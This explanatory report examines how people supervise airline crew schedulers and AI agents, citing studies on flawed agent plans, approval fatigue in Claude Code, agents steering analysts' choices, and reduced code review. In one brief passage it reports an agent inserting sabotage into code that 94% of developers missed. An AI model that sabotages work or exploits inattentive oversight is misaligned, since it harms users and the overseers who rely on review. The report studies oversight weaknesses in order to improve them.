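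The regulator warned IndiGo's chief operating officer for failing to assess how the winter schedule and the new rules would affect operations, according to parent company InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). It also warned managers responsible for crew planning and flight operations, and told IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control center from operational duties.

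To stabilize the airline, the government relaxed two of the night-duty rules for IndiGo until February 10, 2026, which pilots' unions and safety advocates criticized (Deccan Herald (2026)). The regulator also cut IndiGo's winter schedule by 10% until the same date. Both measures created slack, but relaxing the rules did so by getting more hours from tired pilots, whereas the schedule cut reduced the hours the airline needed.

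### What the records leave out about trust

The evidence that schedulers were overloaded is strong at Southwest, where both the airline and the union describe them falling behind. The published findings on IndiGo cover how the airline planned its rosters, but not how many changes its schedulers faced on the worst days or how fast they could process them. A backlog like Southwest's is therefore plausible at IndiGo but unproven.

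The evidence of poorly aligned goals is stronger for IndiGo than for Southwest. The Indian regulator directly criticized IndiGo's pursuit of high utilization. Southwest's union said the airline's two repair programs had poorly matched objectives, but the US government made no finding on whether Southwest's schedule was too ambitious.

Neither case provides direct evidence about trust. Southwest's schedulers worked by hand because the software could not produce usable solutions in time, and they would have had to do so however much they trusted it. After several days of outdated solutions, some may also have stopped looking at new ones, but there is no mention of this in the testimony.

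IndiGo's assurances to the government could reflect overtrust in its planning software, if managers believed a roster that the software wrongly showed as workable. Managers may also have misunderstood the rules, or seen warnings and gone ahead for commercial reasons. The inquiry found deficiencies in "system software support", but its full report is confidential (Patel (2025), in *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December*). The published summaries do not explain what the software did wrong.

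Investigators could learn more about trust from the airlines' logs, much as a record of each ignored prompt would help in the prompt experiments. They would need to know how old the crew data behind each proposed solution was, and whether schedulers who rejected solutions based on old data still used those based on fresh data.

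## People supervising language-model agents that plan and act

Southwest's schedulers fell behind because crew changes arrived faster than they could process them. People who supervise AI agents can have the same problem, since an agent can produce plans, commands and code much faster than anyone can check them.

These agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write answers to requests. On its own, the model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a flight search, a bank's payment system or a computer's command line, and letting it choose which to use next.

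### How an agent plans and acts

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a repair for a broken television at 6 p.m. tomorrow. The agent drafts a plan in ordinary sentences: get the owner's address, find a repair service for the brand, book the visit. It then turns the first step into an action, which consists of a tool's name and the details the tool needs. When the tool returns a result, the agent starts the next step. Some agents write the whole plan before acting, while others revise it after each result.

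The user can approve, edit or reject the plan before the agent starts. While the agent is running, the user can approve or correct each action, or stop it.

A scheduler such as OPS-USERS ranks plans with an objective function, whose weights its designers can inspect and change. A language-model agent usually has no such function. Its goal comes from a written request, which the model interprets using patterns learned in training, and the user can't look up how it weighs speed against cost. It also doesn't normally check its plan against a formal list of constraints, so a plan can read well and still lack a necessary step.

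On the other hand, the user can mention things the designers never thought of. The flood operator, for example, could tell a language-model agent about the cracked levee, but the agent might still send a drone to the wrong levee. Goal alignment then depends on how the agent interprets the request, and the operator has to judge that interpretation from the agent's plan and actions.

### An experiment with six everyday tasks

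In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people get better results when they take part in an agent's planning, its actions or both. They recruited 347 people online and analyzed data from 248, having excluded the rest mostly for failing attention checks. Each person worked on six tasks in a simulation that involved no real money. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than today's, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current agents. People's responses to its errors are more likely to carry over.

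Three tasks came with a flawed plan and three with a correct one. Of the four groups of about 60 people, one had to accept the agent's plan and actions unchanged, one could correct the actions, one could edit the plan, and one could do both. The table shows how often each group got a correct result.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
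| Exchange currency | flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly. Involvement clearly helped on only two tasks, in each case by letting people fix one particular fault. Editing the plan helped with the currency exchange, and correcting the actions helped with the trip, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Even then, more than three-quarters of the people who could have corrected the itinerary ended up with a wrong result.

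Taking part also made the job harder. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, planning affected ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while handling the actions affected ratings of effort and performance. People were less confident about the stages they took part in. Their overall trust in the agent did not differ significantly between groups.

### Why flawed plans looked trustworthy

For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Those who could not edit the plans trusted flawed ones about as often as correct ones (86% to 89%, compared with about 87%). Being able to edit the plans did not improve how well people's trust matched the plans' correctness, and people who handled the actions were no better at judging whether the final result was correct.

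The currency task shows how a plan can mislead a careful reader. The request was to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan listed both transactions, in order and with the right amounts, under a single main step. But the software turned each main step into one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The tutorial had explained this rule, and splitting the step in two would have fixed the problem, yet most people who could edit the plan still got a wrong result. Those who could correct only the actions had no way to add the missing sale.

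People naturally check a plan against the request, and this plan covered everything requested. The fault was in how the software would carry out the plan, which the text did not show. Gaole He and colleagues suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step. A reader would then have seen only one purchase beside a step that listed two transactions.

The trust scores probably exaggerate how badly people judged the plans. People were asked about the outcome, but the researchers scored their answers by the quality of the plan. The credit card plan lacked a step, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time without help, so someone who trusted that plan was usually right about the outcome but still counted as miscalibrated. The currency task avoids this problem because the unedited plan always failed. At least 80% of the people who could not edit that plan still trusted it.

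### When edits made plans worse

The researchers graded each plan from 1 to 5. Editing raised the average grade of the currency plan from 2.0 to about 2.4, but lowered the grades of the TV repair plan and all three correct plans. The alarm plan's grade fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and people who could edit the plan got a correct result significantly less often.

Some decline was almost inevitable, because no edit could raise the grade of a plan that already had a 5. The kinds of edits people made may also have contributed. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. But the agent used those details to fill in its actions. A line giving the day and time of the alarm to cancel may look redundant to someone who has just read the request, and deleting it could leave the agent to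 guess which alarm to cancel.

### How approval changes with experience

People who use an agent every day have more chances to learn when to check it. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and edits computer code and runs commands on the user's machine. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

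This could reflect well-calibrated trust, if experienced users have learned that most steps need no approval and watch for signs of trouble instead. But a person who approves every action can refuse a bad one when asked, and so seldom needs to interrupt. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop a bad action, so interruptions could become more common even if people were watching less closely.

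The users also differ in ways unrelated to learning. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Anthropic points out that manual approval was the default, so some of the increase may come from people changing the settings because they preferred more independence. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could mean that the agent improved, that people paid less attention, or both.

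Interrupting the agent is only part of supervising it. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about the study, reports that the agent stopped to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. Users who wait for these questions rely on the agent to recognize when it needs help.

### Whether people are calibrated or complacent

To tell calibrated trust from complacency, researchers need to measure separately how often people approve the right actions and how often they reject the wrong ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of rejections. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and inserted a clearly dangerous command into one approval prompt in each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

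This is fairly strong evidence of complacency about single commands, but it may overstate the problem because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was arguing for an automated check that replaces most of the prompts. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 the company made it the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans.

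Approval rates are much weaker evidence. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, but most commands are probably safe, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The more serious problem may be that careful checking catches so few dangerous commands for the time it takes. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds (both figures invented). A person who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands would catch one for roughly every ten hours spent on prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

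The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This suggests they examine plans more closely than commands, perhaps because plans are rarer and deal with what the user wants done. The rejection rate does not show that they reject the right plans, since a user may reject a sound plan after changing their mind. Most people in the everyday-task experiment did not spot the flawed plans.

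In that experiment, people with more experience of automated assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's results were correct (a correlation of −0.20). The combined evidence suggests complacency about routine commands, but it remains unclear whether experienced users are better calibrated about an agent's work as a whole.

### When there is no right answer

An operator can also lose influence over the goals of the work without accepting a mistake. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) describes a study in which 50 professional analysts used an AI coding agent to evaluate a program and recommend whether to continue it. The program advised farmers in a fictional cooperative (Turner 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The analysts had to decide, for example, whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Both options were defensible,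 and the agent was randomly assigned one to favor, without the analysts' knowledge.

On four such decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Because the agent's preferences were random, the analysts' own views cannot explain the difference. The effect resembles that of early advice on pilots, except that the advice here was not wrong. The direct effect of the agent's preference on the final recommendation was smaller and not quite significant (p = .069).

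More than half of the analysts later rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent. An operator in this position might report that the agent's goals matched their own, although the agent had supplied many of those goals. Comparing the plan with the operator's stated preferences could reveal this only if someone had recorded those preferences before the agent gave its view.

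### Supervising several agents at once

Developers often start a second agent while they wait for the first to finish. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly did this. Eight of them usually ran three agents at once. Developers did not notice when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which agent was working on what.

Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen that showed which tasks depended on others, a log of each agent's work, and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. Sixteen developers worked on short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and, on average, supervised one more agent at peak. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful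 at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

The formula for how many vehicles one person can handle helps explain this. Suppose an agent works alone for eight minutes and then needs four minutes of the developer's time. The developer can supervise

8 / 4 + 1 = 3 agents

If the developer takes two minutes to notice that an agent has finished, the estimate falls to 8 / 6 + 1, or about 2.3. A dashboard can remove most of that delay, but not the four minutes of checking.

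Thorough checking would often take much longer. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an average adult reads about five. If three agents wrote continuously, a developer who did nothing but read could read about 5% of their output.

The experiment measured how much the developers finished, which is a poor guide to whether they would catch a subtle fault. Long and colleagues describe another study in which more than 100 developers worked with coding agents, and 94% failed to detect sabotage the agent had inserted. Even when a warning appeared, 56% accepted the malicious code.

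### Reviewing twice as many code changes

At many software companies, a colleague reviews each proposed code change, called a pull request, before it becomes part of the product. This review can catch an agent's mistakes, but it creates work for the reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

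AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and estimated that AI multiplied it by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at about the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The table shows how review changed.

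| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Southwest's schedulers could not clear their backlog by approving changes with little scrutiny, because a flight can't leave without a crew. Code reviewers can approve a change after a quick look, and nothing may go wrong for months. Some of the silent approvals were surely sound, though, since a good change may need no comment.

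The share of pull requests that undid, or "reverted", an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But there were more pull requests in total, and the number of reverts per developer rose by about 40%. Revert counts also miss faults that nobody notices, and fewer people were now reading the code closely.

Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. Hao He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix soon after an AI-written change, but this check was coarse. Reverts also do not capture service outages or code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

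Review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% even before such tools existed, so the agents cannot explain the entire gap.

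By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on code without traces of AI. A large volume of AI-written code may therefore reduce the attention that reviewers give other code, although some of the other code may have involved AI that the researchers could not detect.

Reviewers also use AI to keep up. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes to focus on. This saves time, but a reviewer who reads only what the AI points out may not see the faults it missed.

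Hao He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read. One way to choose could be to adapt the referral method that Kaza and colleagues tested on radar objects, sending people the changes where their judgment is likely to help most, and no more than they can read carefully. This would require a reliable estimate of how likely each change is to contain a fault that a reviewer would catch, which revert rates alone cannot provide.
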